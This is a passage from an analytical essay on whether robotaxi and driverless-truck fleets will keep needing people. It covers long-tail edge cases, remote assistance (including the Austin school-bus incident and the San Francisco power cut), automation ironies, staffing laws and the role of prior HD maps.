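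A growing fleet can meet more new situations every day even as each car meets fewer. Suppose Waymo grows from 4,000 cars to 20,000, as it reportedly plans, and its accumulated experience also grows fivefold. If a is 0.5, each car will meet new kinds of situations at 45 percent of the old rate, but the whole fleet will meet 2.2 times as many a day. If a is 0.8, each car's rate will fall only to 72 percent, and the fleet's total will rise to 3.6 times its old level. Waymo could then correctly report that its cars need less help per mile while the public sees more robotaxis in unusual trouble.

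This agrees with a rule of thumb in Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that each tenfold increase in fleet size turns a new batch of quirks into problems. A one-in-a-million situation hardly matters for a fleet of ten cars, but a company with a million cars has to deal with it.

The same formula also partly supports the other side. In an unchanging world, a long tail makes the rate per mile fall very slowly, but the rate never stops falling, so the need for people is not permanent. The rate levels off only if the world keeps changing. Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, points out in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023) that driving models need constant updates for new vehicles, scooters, construction zones and traffic patterns. If such changes arrive steadily, the rate for a fleet of a given size will level off above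 zero, because some cars will always meet a change before engineers have prepared them for it.

### Systems that handle what they have never seen

All of these calculations assume that an ADS must encounter a kind of situation before it can handle it. An ordinary driver can usually handle a new one, despite driving fewer miles in a lifetime than Waymo's fleet drives in a week. Koopman, for example, once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the road, and slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. He would have hit the leash if he had driven between them.

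That story supports his view that people are good at "muddling through", but it also shows the limit of the long-tail argument. Koopman only had to notice that something was wrong, slow down and work out a cause, which took no earlier experience of dogs on invisible leashes. A long tail therefore requires something that can reason about new situations, and people are the familiar example. The next section considers whether another AI could do a remote assistant's job.

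Developers have some grounds for expecting their software to generalise. *Self-Driving Taxis Scale Up* reports Waymo's finding that forecasts of how other road users will move improve predictably with more data and computing power. Kodiak, a driverless-truck company, claims that precise testing and simulation can ensure its system handles scenarios that might occur once in a lifetime of driving. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and better average forecasts don't guarantee good behaviour in the rarest cases.

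Waymo has warned against expecting too much from newer approaches. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), the company found that its models could perceive their surroundings far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Software can't reason about an object that its sensors don't detect. Axios also notes that the warning serves the interests of Waymo, whose head start comes from years of testing and data.

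Koopman accepts that generalisation helps. His post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) proposed using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations. He now expects large general-purpose models and computer-generated training data to help cars handle more rare situations, but doubts that they will be enough. To show that extra training can fail, he cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. School buses are common, so the case is weak evidence about rare events, but it undermines the assumption that engineers can fix any problem they have seen.

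Cummings doubts the software's judgement. In a talk summarised by the National Academies, she ranked tasks from skills through rules and knowledge to expertise, and argued that each step is harder to automate, especially under high uncertainty. Her 2023 article describes a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from a normal bus's dimensions, and rejected data from the lidar, which had detected the bus correctly. A person would have believed what they saw. But we can't infer from one failure of 2023 software what later systems can do.

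A direct test would measure how well an ADS handles kinds of situations it has not seen before. Engineers would sort situations into kinds by judgement, remove some kinds from the training data, and record how often the ADS handled them safely without help. They would repeat the test with each new version. If the success rate climbed close to 100 percent, the number of unseen kinds would matter much less, but if it stalled, the power-law calculations would be a fair guide to the future.

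New cities offer a less artificial test. Waymo could compare how often its cars requested help per mile during the first month in its second city and in its fifteenth, adjusting for differences between the cities and in how readily the cars request help. It would also have to count the mistakes cars made without requesting help, because an overconfident fleet could send few requests and still generalise badly. Koopman warns that machine learning is often overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and reports that robotaxis from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete. Only the companies have the data for these comparisons.

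### Police officers, hand signals and blocked lanes

A sign's meaning can depend on who is holding it and why. When a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, traffic must stay stopped, but when she lets it hang at her side, drivers can disregard it. A student wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign on it has no authority over traffic. Koopman uses these cases to illustrate the long tail of rare driving situations, but they also raise a separate problem, because many people on the road direct, permit, object and negotiate, and driving law and custom assume that somebody is in the car for them to deal with.

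Koopman and Widen argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that removing the driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns, because industry standards still assume human supervision. Koopman's slides (2024) list what a driver used to handle, including surprises, staying within the vehicle's operating limits, interpreting rules so as to "do the right thing", and respecting legal and ethical constraints.

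Reading an officer's direction correctly is a matter of competence. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the ADS has to recognise the officer, understand the gesture and know that it overrides the signal. That may be very hard, but an ADS that understood the scene well enough could obey without human help. This part of the argument therefore depends, again, on how well an ADS can generalise.

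Emergencies are harder because the people in charge may need the vehicle to do something immediately. Cummings reports that Cruise cars drove through active firefighting scenes and over downed power lines, and that a firefighter once had to knock out a window to remove one of the cars. Koopman describes a Waymo car, with a passenger inside, that couldn't handle a road closure caused by a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area. A police officer had to get in and move it. The officer and the firefighter did field response work for companies that didn't employ them. A fair count of human support should include their time, which wouldn't appear in any company's staffing figures.

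An ADS may understand a dispute on the road and still be unable to settle it. For example, a robotaxi and a van might meet head-on beside a row of parked lorries, with room for only one to pass. Two human drivers would settle this with a wave or an argument. An ADS can always give way, with some delay, unless the traffic behind it leaves no room to reverse. Then somebody has to persuade the van's driver to move. A remote worker could try over the car's loudspeaker, and a machine with a good enough voice might do equally well, but neither could compel the driver as a police officer could.

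Responsibility is a stronger reason for involving a person. Suppose a car has to cross a solid line to get round a fallen tree. Changing Lanes, a newsletter on transport, takes the industry's side and describes the remote human as a trusted source of information and the ADS as ultimately responsible for what it does. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, rejects this because a car is not a legal person and so can't be held responsible for anything. He is right about the car, but the company that runs it is a legal person and could answer for a decision that no employee approved at the time. Having someone legally responsible therefore doesn't require having a person on call. Legislators might still insist on a human decision, but that would be a legal duty rather than a remaining need for human help.

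### Freight work that better driving leaves alone

Even a perfect automated driving system, which would never need driving advice, would not couple a trailer. Bibby and colleagues made a similar point in a 1975 paper, which Lisanne Bainbridge quotes in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). They observed that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement.

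Driverless trucks illustrate this well because much of the job happens while the truck is stationary. If each trip takes two hours of human work to couple, inspect, load and unload, whatever the distance, that comes to 10 hours per 1,000 miles on 200-mile trips and 2 hours on 1,000-mile trips. Waymo's remote assistance uses about 2.9 staffed hours per 1,000 miles, on the figures in the previous section. If two hours is realistic, a short-haul trucking company would need far more labour at the ends of its trips than Waymo needs to advise its cars, and improvements in driving would not reduce that labour.

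Removing the driver can even make some of this work less efficient. A driver who travels with the load is already there when it needs checking. Without one, the company needs somebody at each end of the trip and must pay them for any time they spend waiting for a late truck.

This argument is the easiest to prove but the weakest support for the claim that people will always be needed, because a different machine might do the work that better driving software cannot. Coupling the same trailers in the same yard every day is much more predictable than driving through a city, so the long-tail argument hardly applies to it. Securing an awkward load is less predictable. The work requires physical handling as well as judgement, and a later section examines how much of it machines can already do.

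### What automation leaves to people

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process industries such as chemical manufacturing, with some examples from aircraft. She noticed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the operator with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Automation removes the easy parts of a job first, which can make the difficult parts harder.

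People lose skills they seldom use and are slower to recall knowledge they seldom need. They also lose track of what the system is doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who takes over in an emergency has to act on very little information. People can't keep watch continuously either, because even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

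Applied to driverless fleets, her argument implies that requests for help will become harder on average as they become fewer. Suppose a fleet sends 100 requests a day, of which 90 take 20 seconds each and 10 take three minutes each. The easy and hard requests each take half an hour in total. If better software eliminates every easy request, the company can announce a 90 percent reduction in requests, but its assistants' work will fall by only half. The average request will take 180 seconds instead of 36. In the cost equation of the previous section, h rises as r falls, so a company that multiplies its falling request rate by the old handling time will overestimate its savings. Testing this prediction would require companies to publish both the number of requests and how long they take.

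Remote assistance avoids some of the problems Bainbridge described. Assistants who answer requests don't have to watch a quiet screen for hours. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, as it is when a robotaxi stops in a side street. Stopping also gives an assistant time to think, and Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

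Remote operators do less well when the situation is changing quickly. Koopman estimates that a remote driver who joins in the middle of a crisis might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026) reports a case from Cummings in which a Waymo operator told a car to turn left at a traffic light that looked yellow on the video feed but had already turned red. In such a case, an onboard system that could see the light clearly would do better than the remote operator.

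Bainbridge expected people to keep a substantial role in automated systems, but two of her reasons fit other explanations better than necessity. Automating some kinds of operation might cost more than the product justified, which is the cheap-labour explanation, and the public might refuse to accept a risky system with no human in it. The tasks that designers can't think how to automate are better evidence for necessity, but their number shrinks as designers learn more. Bainbridge acknowledged this when, after remarking that help for overloaded operators had pushed computers to their limits, she added that technology "has a way of catching up with such remarks".

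Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training people to step in. Waymo retrains its remote assistance agents every six months, according to Axios. As routine requests disappear, the agents will get less practice on the job and will have to gain more of their skill from those sessions.

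## Remote assistance: whether the need for it can fall to zero

Remote assistants never touch the vehicle, and they learn about the road only through its cameras and other sensors. They contribute only their interpretation of the scene. Whether fleets will always need a person to provide it depends on what happens during a request, how often requests occur, and whether anything else could answer them.

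### One request from start to finish

Companies differ in what triggers a request. A Waymo car sends one whenever more context might help, even if it could confidently go on. A Motional car usually stops or slows to a crawl first, then sends a description of the situation with a plan for getting through it. In *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs*, Le Large, Brecht and colleagues (2025) used a much cruder trigger in a simulation, where the vehicle requested help after standing still for 25 seconds. They suggest a longer wait near traffic lights and in jams, where standing still is normal.

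At Waymo, the request goes to an agent who is free and certified for that type of question. The agent sees the camera feeds and 3D picture described earlier. Zoox's assistants can also hear the audio that the automated driving system (ADS) receives and see its planned next action.

A remote assistant may answer with a yes or no, a choice of lane, or a path. On average, a Waymo car gets the answer within "a matter of seconds", including the connection delay. Helping a vehicle past an obstacle can take longer, as it did in a simulation by Le Large and colleagues, in which the vehicle's perception system mistook a smoking manhole cover for something blocking the road.

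| Seconds from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The vehicle stops in front of the smoke |
| 31 | It requests help |
| 57 | The operator changes the planner's limits so that it may go through |
| 61 | The operator approves the path that the planner proposes |
| 78 | The vehicle is past, and the operator hands back control |

The operator spent 47 seconds on the request, more than half of it before sending anything. This was a single demonstration, so we can't infer from it how long such requests usually take. The operator also had to watch until the vehicle was clear, whereas Waymo's agents return to the pool once the car has their advice and proceeds.

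Before acting on advice, the ADS checks it against its own perception of the road. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. This check works well for obstacles the car can detect, but badly when the car's perception is the problem. The simulated vehicle had to drive through something it had classified as an obstacle, and it would have rejected the correct advice if it had relied on that classification. Vehicles often request advice because they lack information, which also limits how well they can check the advice they receive.

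If the connection fails, the car is supposed to bring itself to a safe stop. But a slow answer from a remote agent can leave it waiting, possibly in a traffic lane. Waymo's McNamara claims that the automated driving system usually resolves its question before the agent replies. Waymo explained in 2024 that this can happen because the scene changes, such as when an obstacle moves.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

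The school-bus case mentioned earlier began shortly before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, when an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. According to preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, and it asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, four other vehicles passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without a crash.

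The car had done the right thing until it received the advice. It had asked what the bus's signals were doing, and the agent's answer was wrong. The car's safety check could not easily have caught the mistake, because the road ahead was clear. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence, or had seen outdated information because of a slow connection. The agent was not working at one of Waymo's overseas centres, so the mistake did not come from there.

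A car could give its own judgement more weight. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98 percent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is:

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16 percent

That chance is far too high to justify driving past children. It would fall to about 0.4 percent if a second agent independently gave the same answer. Requiring two agents to agree would double the human work on these requests. Alternatively, the car could have waited until the bus left, which would have delayed it briefly but required no human help.

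We can't work out from one case how often agents make mistakes, but the case does show that they make some. The fair standard for a machine that might replace them is therefore their actual error rate.

### When stopping is not enough

Waiting is safe behind a school bus because the law requires the surrounding traffic to wait too. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Stopping Fails* that the minimal risk condition often relies on the surroundings being able to adapt to a stationary vehicle, which doesn't hold elsewhere. They gathered 11 incidents from news reports, public hearings and city records. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't clear the road. In Austin, several cars pulled over because of severe weather but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

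The most serious recent case followed a 2026 shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital. A robotaxi stopped in the road and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until first responders steered the robotaxi away. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the incident as exposing the limits of remote supervision when somebody needs urgent intervention.

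The incidents listed by Tandon and colleagues include a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine, and cars that failed to stop when they should have, driving through emergency scenes or away from police. The list doesn't measure how often stopping fails, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently. Still, a few clear cases are enough to refute the idea that a fleet could replace all remote assistance with stopping and lose only time.

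These cases don't show that remote assistants solve the problem either. Waymo has agents on duty at all hours, yet first responders in Austin still had to move the car themselves. Tandon and colleagues think cars should be able to take instructions directly from people at the scene. They cite a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. However, its developers tested it under controlled conditions with a limited set of gestures, and even at that rate it would misread about 30 in every 1,000. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures, according to a review by the inspection company TÜV SÜD. A car that can follow a police officer's gestures needs remote assistance less, but it still depends on a person.

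### Whether requests are becoming rarer

The best-known figures on how often robotaxis get help are from Cruise in 2023. Le Large and colleagues repeat figures of about 1.5 workers per vehicle and an intervention every 2.5 miles. Cruise reported one request every four to five miles, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied that its cars got help 2 to 4 percent of the time.

Cruise's own figures are consistent with each other. At an average of 12 mph, a car would take 22.5 minutes to drive 4.5 miles, and 2 to 4 percent of that time is 27 to 54 seconds per request. But the figures describe one young fleet at one moment, so they are only a starting point for comparison.

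Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey, only Waymo claimed that its requests for help per mile had fallen. Waymo's McNamara gave no figures to support that claim or his claim that the automated driving system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

Waymo has used the phrase "vast majority" for years, but has applied it to different things. In August 2023, the company applied it to events in which a car stopped, or would once have stopped, and then resolved the situation without assistance (Waymo, 2023). In 2024 it applied the phrase to situations in which a car might contact an agent, and in 2026 to requests that a car had already sent. The phrase is also vague enough to hide a large change. If the share that cars resolved alone had risen from 80 to 99 percent, the share left for agents would have fallen from 20 to 1 percent, and "vast majority" would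 have been accurate throughout.

The claim about early resolution is more useful as evidence of what the requests are for. If a car resolves a request before anyone answers, it didn't need the answer, so the number of requests overstates how much cars need help, perhaps by a lot. The requests that cars don't resolve themselves are probably harder than average, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument.

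### From 90 percent to 6 percent at Motional

Motional gave the most specific figure. Wempe wrote that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual static obstacles, and that better lane changing and avoidance have since cut that share to about 6 percent. Because these are shares of all interactions, they are consistent with very different trends in the number of interactions per mile. The table shows three such trends, each starting from an assumed 100 interactions per 1,000 miles.

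| | Static obstacles | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Now, if everything else stayed the same | 0.6 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Now, if the total stayed the same | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Now, if the total doubled | 12 | 188 | 200 |

In the first trend, Motional's cars need help about a ninth as often as in 2022. In the last, they need it twice as often, perhaps because the company has moved to harder streets or asks its staff to approve more plans. The shares show only that requests involving static obstacles went from nine times as common as all other requests combined to about one-sixteenth as common. Without any progress on obstacles, other requests would have had to rise enormously to produce that change, so Wempe's explanation is believable.

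Even so, Motional's engineers seem to have removed most of the need for human help with unusual obstacles in about four years, through ordinary software improvements. In 2022, somebody could have cited those obstacles as the typical case in which a robotaxi needs a person. The most common reason for human help at one time is therefore poor evidence of a lasting need. The kinds of request that replaced it could also be temporary, or they could belong to the long tail.

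### What the companies' silence allows us to infer

McNamara called the frequency of assistance a trade secret and said disclosing it would show competitors how Waymo's engineering was progressing. May Mobility wrote that such numbers can't be compared and could mislead because there are no standard measures. Aurora's Interiano wrote only that the frequency varies, and Tesla did not address the question in its published answers. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey takes the refusals as a reason to doubt how autonomous the vehicles are.

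May Mobility has a point, because a cautious car may request help far more often than a reckless one with worse software. The refusals to share figures are also weak evidence that the figures are high, since companies commonly keep operating data from competitors. But a company whose cars almost never needed help would have good reason to advertise it. None of the seven has done so, which slightly suggests that none has reduced its need for help to nearly zero.

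Waymo's staffing allows at most 10.6 seconds of agents' time per mile, as calculated earlier, but we can infer much less about how often the cars get help. If agents are busy for half of their shifts and spend 20 seconds on each request, the cars get an answer every 3.8 miles, slightly more often than Cruise's cars sent requests in 2023. If agents are busy for a tenth of their shifts and spend a minute on each request, the cars get an answer every 57 miles. Both scenarios are consistent with everything Waymo has published.

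Markey also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That proportion would be more informative than the frequency of sessions because it excludes those in which a human only confirmed what the ADS was going to do anyway. It would still include changes that made no difference or, as in Austin, made things worse. Waymo has told California's utilities regulator that only an expert review of each stop can establish whether the car needed the assistance it got. Even the companies may therefore not know how much assistance their cars still need, although they have the recordings to estimate it.

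### Confirmation requests in a power cut

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, tested how much Waymo's cars depend on human confirmation. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a check before crossing. Waymo (2026) told the utilities regulator in a filing that the cars wait at the junction until an agent responds. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

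Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on. In the rest, at most 63 cases, people had to retrieve the car. The 96 percent would include cars that drove on after an agent's confirmation, so it doesn't measure how often cars managed without help. Some robotaxis also blocked others. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

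According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. By the end of January 2026, Waymo had a system for marking blacked-out regions, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. The checks were therefore largely a precaution that Waymo could change with software in about six weeks. By Waymo's own account, the cheap-labour explanation fits the checks well. Agents were available, so Waymo kept using them after it could have begun to cut back.

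The change may still leave some work for people. If an employee has to confirm the blackout before the system marks the region, one human decision replaces thousands, but the need for people doesn't fall to zero. It is also unclear whether Waymo gave up any safety. That depends on how often its cars made mistakes at dark signals with and without human confirmation.

### Whether an AI could do the assistant's job

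Software could answer the question about the school bus. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so it could receive the car's camera feed and the same question as the agent in Michigan. The agent relies on the car's sensors, so the model would not need any others. This makes remote assistance a better candidate for automation than physical work such as changing a tyre.

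A car might contact a second AI instead of relying on its own because a data centre can run a larger model than the car's computer can. The remote model might also use information from other cars nearby, and if its developers trained it separately, it could act as an independent second opinion. If engineers later fitted the same model into the car, the car would not need to send a request. Whether the model ran remotely or in the car, the human work would disappear if the model was good enough.

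Recent research mostly uses such models to help the remote assistant. *FleetAgent* (2026) presents a cloud-based language model that monitors a large fleet. Each vehicle sends it a compact description of the scene and the planned path instead of video. The model rates how urgently the vehicle needs attention and writes a short explanation, so that an operator switching between vehicles can quickly understand the situation. The operator still decides what to do. To train and evaluate such systems, the researchers assembled alternative driving plans with urgency scores and descriptions that people had checked.

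*Image Segmentation with Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar division of labour. An operator might circle a group of people on the screen and ask what they are doing, or draw a path and tell the car that the path is safe. A model in the vehicle would connect these words and marks to the scene. This design still requires the person's judgement, but each request should take less time.

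There appears to be no published test in which a model takes the remote assistant's place and answers real requests. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of models that turn images and language into driving actions, says they generalise better but lists handling rare situations reliably as a core unsolved challenge. Tandon and colleagues report that vision-language models struggle to interpret pedestrians' moving gestures and perform poorly when conditions differ from their training. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes a consensus among experts that automated vehicles will need remote human intervention for the foreseeable future. That consensus is a forecast, though, and it predates the newest models.

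### How to compare a model with an assistant

People find the job difficult too. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated vehicles through roadworks, with one to four requests arriving at once. Each participant handled 30 requests and had two minutes to resolve each group that arrived together. They used three methods: choosing among paths the system offered, placing points for the vehicle to follow, and drawing a path with the mouse.

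Participants clearly preferred choosing among offered paths, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw paths themselves. They could handle several requests at once, but less well, and pilot tests had found four at once very demanding. None of the participants were professionals, and the simulation had no connection delay, so the results don't show how trained agents would perform. But they suggest that the job is easiest for people when software has already done most of it. If the software can produce a short list that includes the right path, a model then only has to learn to rank the list, which is a much narrower task.

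Waymo already has what it would need to compare a model directly with its human agents. McNamara wrote that the company logs every interaction, trains agents on playbacks of recorded events, and grades them on correctness and handling time. Waymo could give a model the same recordings and have senior staff grade both sets of answers without knowing which were the model's. It could then run the model alongside its agents on live requests, without sending the model's answers to the cars.

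A statistical rule of thumb gives the number of requests such a test would take. If a model makes no serious mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of serious mistakes is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 requests without a serious mistake. If Waymo's cars got one answer every 50 miles in early 2026, they produced 80,000 requests a week, so the test would take less than three days. Testing rare kinds of request would take far longer, and the necessity explanation depends on those.

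The test should also measure whether the model makes the same mistakes as the ADS. Suppose each misreads 2 percent of difficult scenes. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 0.04 percent of those scenes. If they learned from the same data and make all the same mistakes, both will be wrong in the full 2 percent, and the model will catch none of the ADS's errors. A person may be wrong as often as the model but in different scenes, and would then catch errors that the model misses.

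### From a few requests to none

A model could be useful even if it answered only the requests for which it has high confidence and passed the rest to people. If a fleet sent 10,000 requests a day and the model handled 99 percent, people would still get 100. One person could easily handle that many, but keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees. Automating the last 1 percent would save only those few salaries, so a fleet with no remote assistants probably won't appear as soon as one becomes possible.

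Remote agents also do work other than interpreting scenes. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. An automatic system could make the call and pull the car over, but the police and an injured person may reasonably want to talk to somebody who can make decisions for the company.

A company that abolished remote assistance would have to decide what its cars should do when both the ADS and the model were unsure. The cars could wait, but they might block traffic or an ambulance. They could take the most likely option and accept more mistakes. Or the company could send a crew, which would replace a minute of remote work with perhaps an hour of work in the field. Eliminating remote assistants can therefore increase the total amount of human support.

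Present evidence suggests that the need for remote assistance can fall far below its 2023 level. Two large groups of requests, Waymo's confirmation checks and Motional's static obstacles, seemed to need people but turned out to be solvable with ordinary engineering. Neither case shows that the remaining requests will be solved too. But the view that fleets depend on human support by necessity lacks an example of a common kind of request that resisted a serious effort to automate the answer. Its best evidence comes from rare situations, and only the companies know how often these occur.

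### When the law requires a person

Some rules regulate remote staff without requiring a company to have them. California's motor vehicle department, for instance, reviews Nuro's remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits. Zoox's federal exemption expressly allows remote assistance, subject to training and reporting requirements.

Other rules do require a person or a link to one. California requires companies that test driverless cars to maintain a communication link between each car and a remote operator, who must be able to talk to passengers. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 let fully driverless taxis rely on remote safety operators, but require at least one for every three vehicles.

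These duties can far exceed the technical need. At the Chinese ratio, a fleet with 3,000 cars on the road would need 1,000 remote operators on duty, while Waymo had about 70 for a fleet of that size. In Germany, an AI could not legally replace a human supervisor even if it made fewer mistakes than any human.

In the United States, the law is less of a reason for companies to use remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for it, and California's rules don't apply in Austin, where a Waymo car sent a question about a school bus to someone in Michigan. Waymo evidently had reasons other than the law for wanting an answer. If a government repealed a strict staffing rule, any cuts companies then made to their remote workforce would show how many of those workers they had employed only to comply.

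## Prior maps: shortcut or requirement

A remote assistant's answer helps one car once, whereas mapping staff help every vehicle that later uses the street. If software did the mapping, a fleet could depend completely on its prior map without depending on anybody to make it. Whether driverless vehicles need prior maps is therefore a separate question from whether people are needed to make them.

### What a prior map holds

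Companies usually call a detailed prior map a high-definition (HD) map. Aurora's *The Atlas* (2019) describes one with two layers. The first is a 3D model of buildings, vegetation and other fixed objects, and the second marks the lanes, stop signs and traffic lights.

The automated driving system (ADS) uses the 3D model to work out where it is. Satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, enough to place a car in the wrong lane, and it struggles in tunnels and between skyscrapers. The ADS therefore compares the stored shapes with what its sensors detect. Suppose that, from its estimated position, a building's corner should be 41.5 metres ahead, but the lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, finds it at 40 metres. The vehicle is probably 1.5 metres further forward than it estimated. A common method does this for thousands of points at once by making the following sum as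 small as possible:

Σ ‖R·pᵢ + t − mᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a point the sensors measured and mᵢ is the matching point on the map. The best-fitting rotation R and shift t give the vehicle's direction and position.

The map only needs to be accurate near the vehicle. Aurora divides its map into pieces about the size of a city block and places each one relative to its neighbours. Fitting all the data into a single global coordinate frame can distort it, in a bad case by about the width of a lane. Separate pieces also let Aurora add a new stop sign to the map without recalculating the rest of the city.

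The second layer helps the ADS anticipate. Aurora's trucks can prepare for a stop sign that is faded or hidden by a parked car. When another vehicle approaches a junction, a Waymo car can check its map to see whether that vehicle has a stop sign, and react early if the vehicle is going too fast to stop. Waymo also puts local rules on its maps, such as San Francisco's 10 mph limit for passing a stopped bus at certain boarding areas (Waymo, 2020).

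### Who makes the map and keeps it current

People drive the streets first to map them. In 2020, Waymo's staff drove cars with sensors down every street of a new area and tested each map before sharing it with the fleet. In Tokyo, the taxi company Nihon Kotsu and its partner GO drive manually to map the city for Waymo.

Labelling used to take much more human work. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people marking road geometry to the centimetre, arranging it into routes and validating the result. In 2019 Aurora's staff drew most of the labels, although software already added some, such as traffic lights. In February 2026, Aurora (2026) claimed that after a single manual drive its software helped to build new maps "with little to no human assistance". Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), from the same day, says only that the software builds "portions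 of the map" this way, which implies that people still do some of the work on other portions.

The fleet can do most of the map updating itself. Waymo's cars compare their sensor data with the map, and if a road has changed, they can reroute and alert the operations centre and the other cars. They upload the data automatically, and in 2020 the mapping team checked it only in some cases. CCJ's *Aurora launches 2.0 Beta version of its autonomous platform* reports that Aurora's map updates take hours to release.

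We can estimate how much human work mapping adds to a large fleet. Suppose a city has 5,000 miles of streets and a survey driver covers each one in both directions at 12 mph, which takes about 830 hours. If 300 cars then drive as much as Waymo's average car did in early 2026, they cover almost 21 million miles in a year, so the survey adds 0.04 hours of work per 1,000 miles. Even if labelling and checking took 20 times as long as the survey, they would add 0.8 hours per 1,000 miles, compared with the 2.9 staffed hours Waymo spent on remote assistance. A company just starting in a city with ten cars would need 30 times as much mapping work per mile as the 300-car fleet.

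A larger fleet also finds changes sooner. Those 300 cars would pass an average point on the street network about every two hours, while ten cars would pass it every two and a half days. Both fleets would pass quiet streets less often. Here the cars depend on data, which gets easier to collect as the fleet grows, without a matching increase in staff.

However quickly a fleet shares map updates, some car has to be the first to meet each change. That car must notice that the map is wrong and either find its own way through, stop or request help. Every map-based fleet therefore needs some ability to drive without a correct map. But getting past one changed block is much easier than driving a whole city without a correct map, because the rest of the map still helps the car locate itself.

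### Building a map while driving

A vehicle can also make its own map as it drives, which researchers call online mapping. A neural network combines images from cameras around the vehicle into a view from above, then draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings on it. Many networks also use earlier images to fill in anything another vehicle is blocking from view. The ADS plans its path on the resulting map. The network usually learns by comparing its drawings with maps that people have labelled, but people don't have to label each new street the vehicle visits.

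The main weakness is limited range. A standard test covers an area 60 metres long and 30 metres wide around the vehicle, so the map extends about 30 metres ahead. A truck at 65 mph covers that in about one second. Aurora considers objects up to 200 to 300 metres away important. *AMap* (2025) describes a case where a system failed to draw a ramp ahead and then planned a dangerous path straight on.

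Satellite images can fill in some of what the cameras miss without anyone having to survey the street. In *ReSMap* (2026), a system that used them scored 54.9 out of 100 for finding the right map elements in the right places, while a leading system that used only cameras scored 40.3. With every camera switched off, a simpler version of the satellite system still scored 40.1. But a satellite image is also a kind of prior, and it won't show roadworks that began after it was taken.

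*Driver2Map* (2026) warns that online mapping methods, including its own, remain laboratory prototypes tested mainly on recorded data. Its method also requires people to select matching landmarks by hand for each city, although the researchers expect software to replace this step. The warning covers published research and may not apply to the private systems companies use on the road.

### Driving with the map, the cameras or neither

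Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested how well a planner drives with a map but no live camera images. They started with a planner that uses cameras and no prior map, then replaced the camera images with either a detailed prior map or "memories", which are compressed records of what cameras detected on earlier drives past the same place. Every version also received the vehicle's speed and a navigation command.

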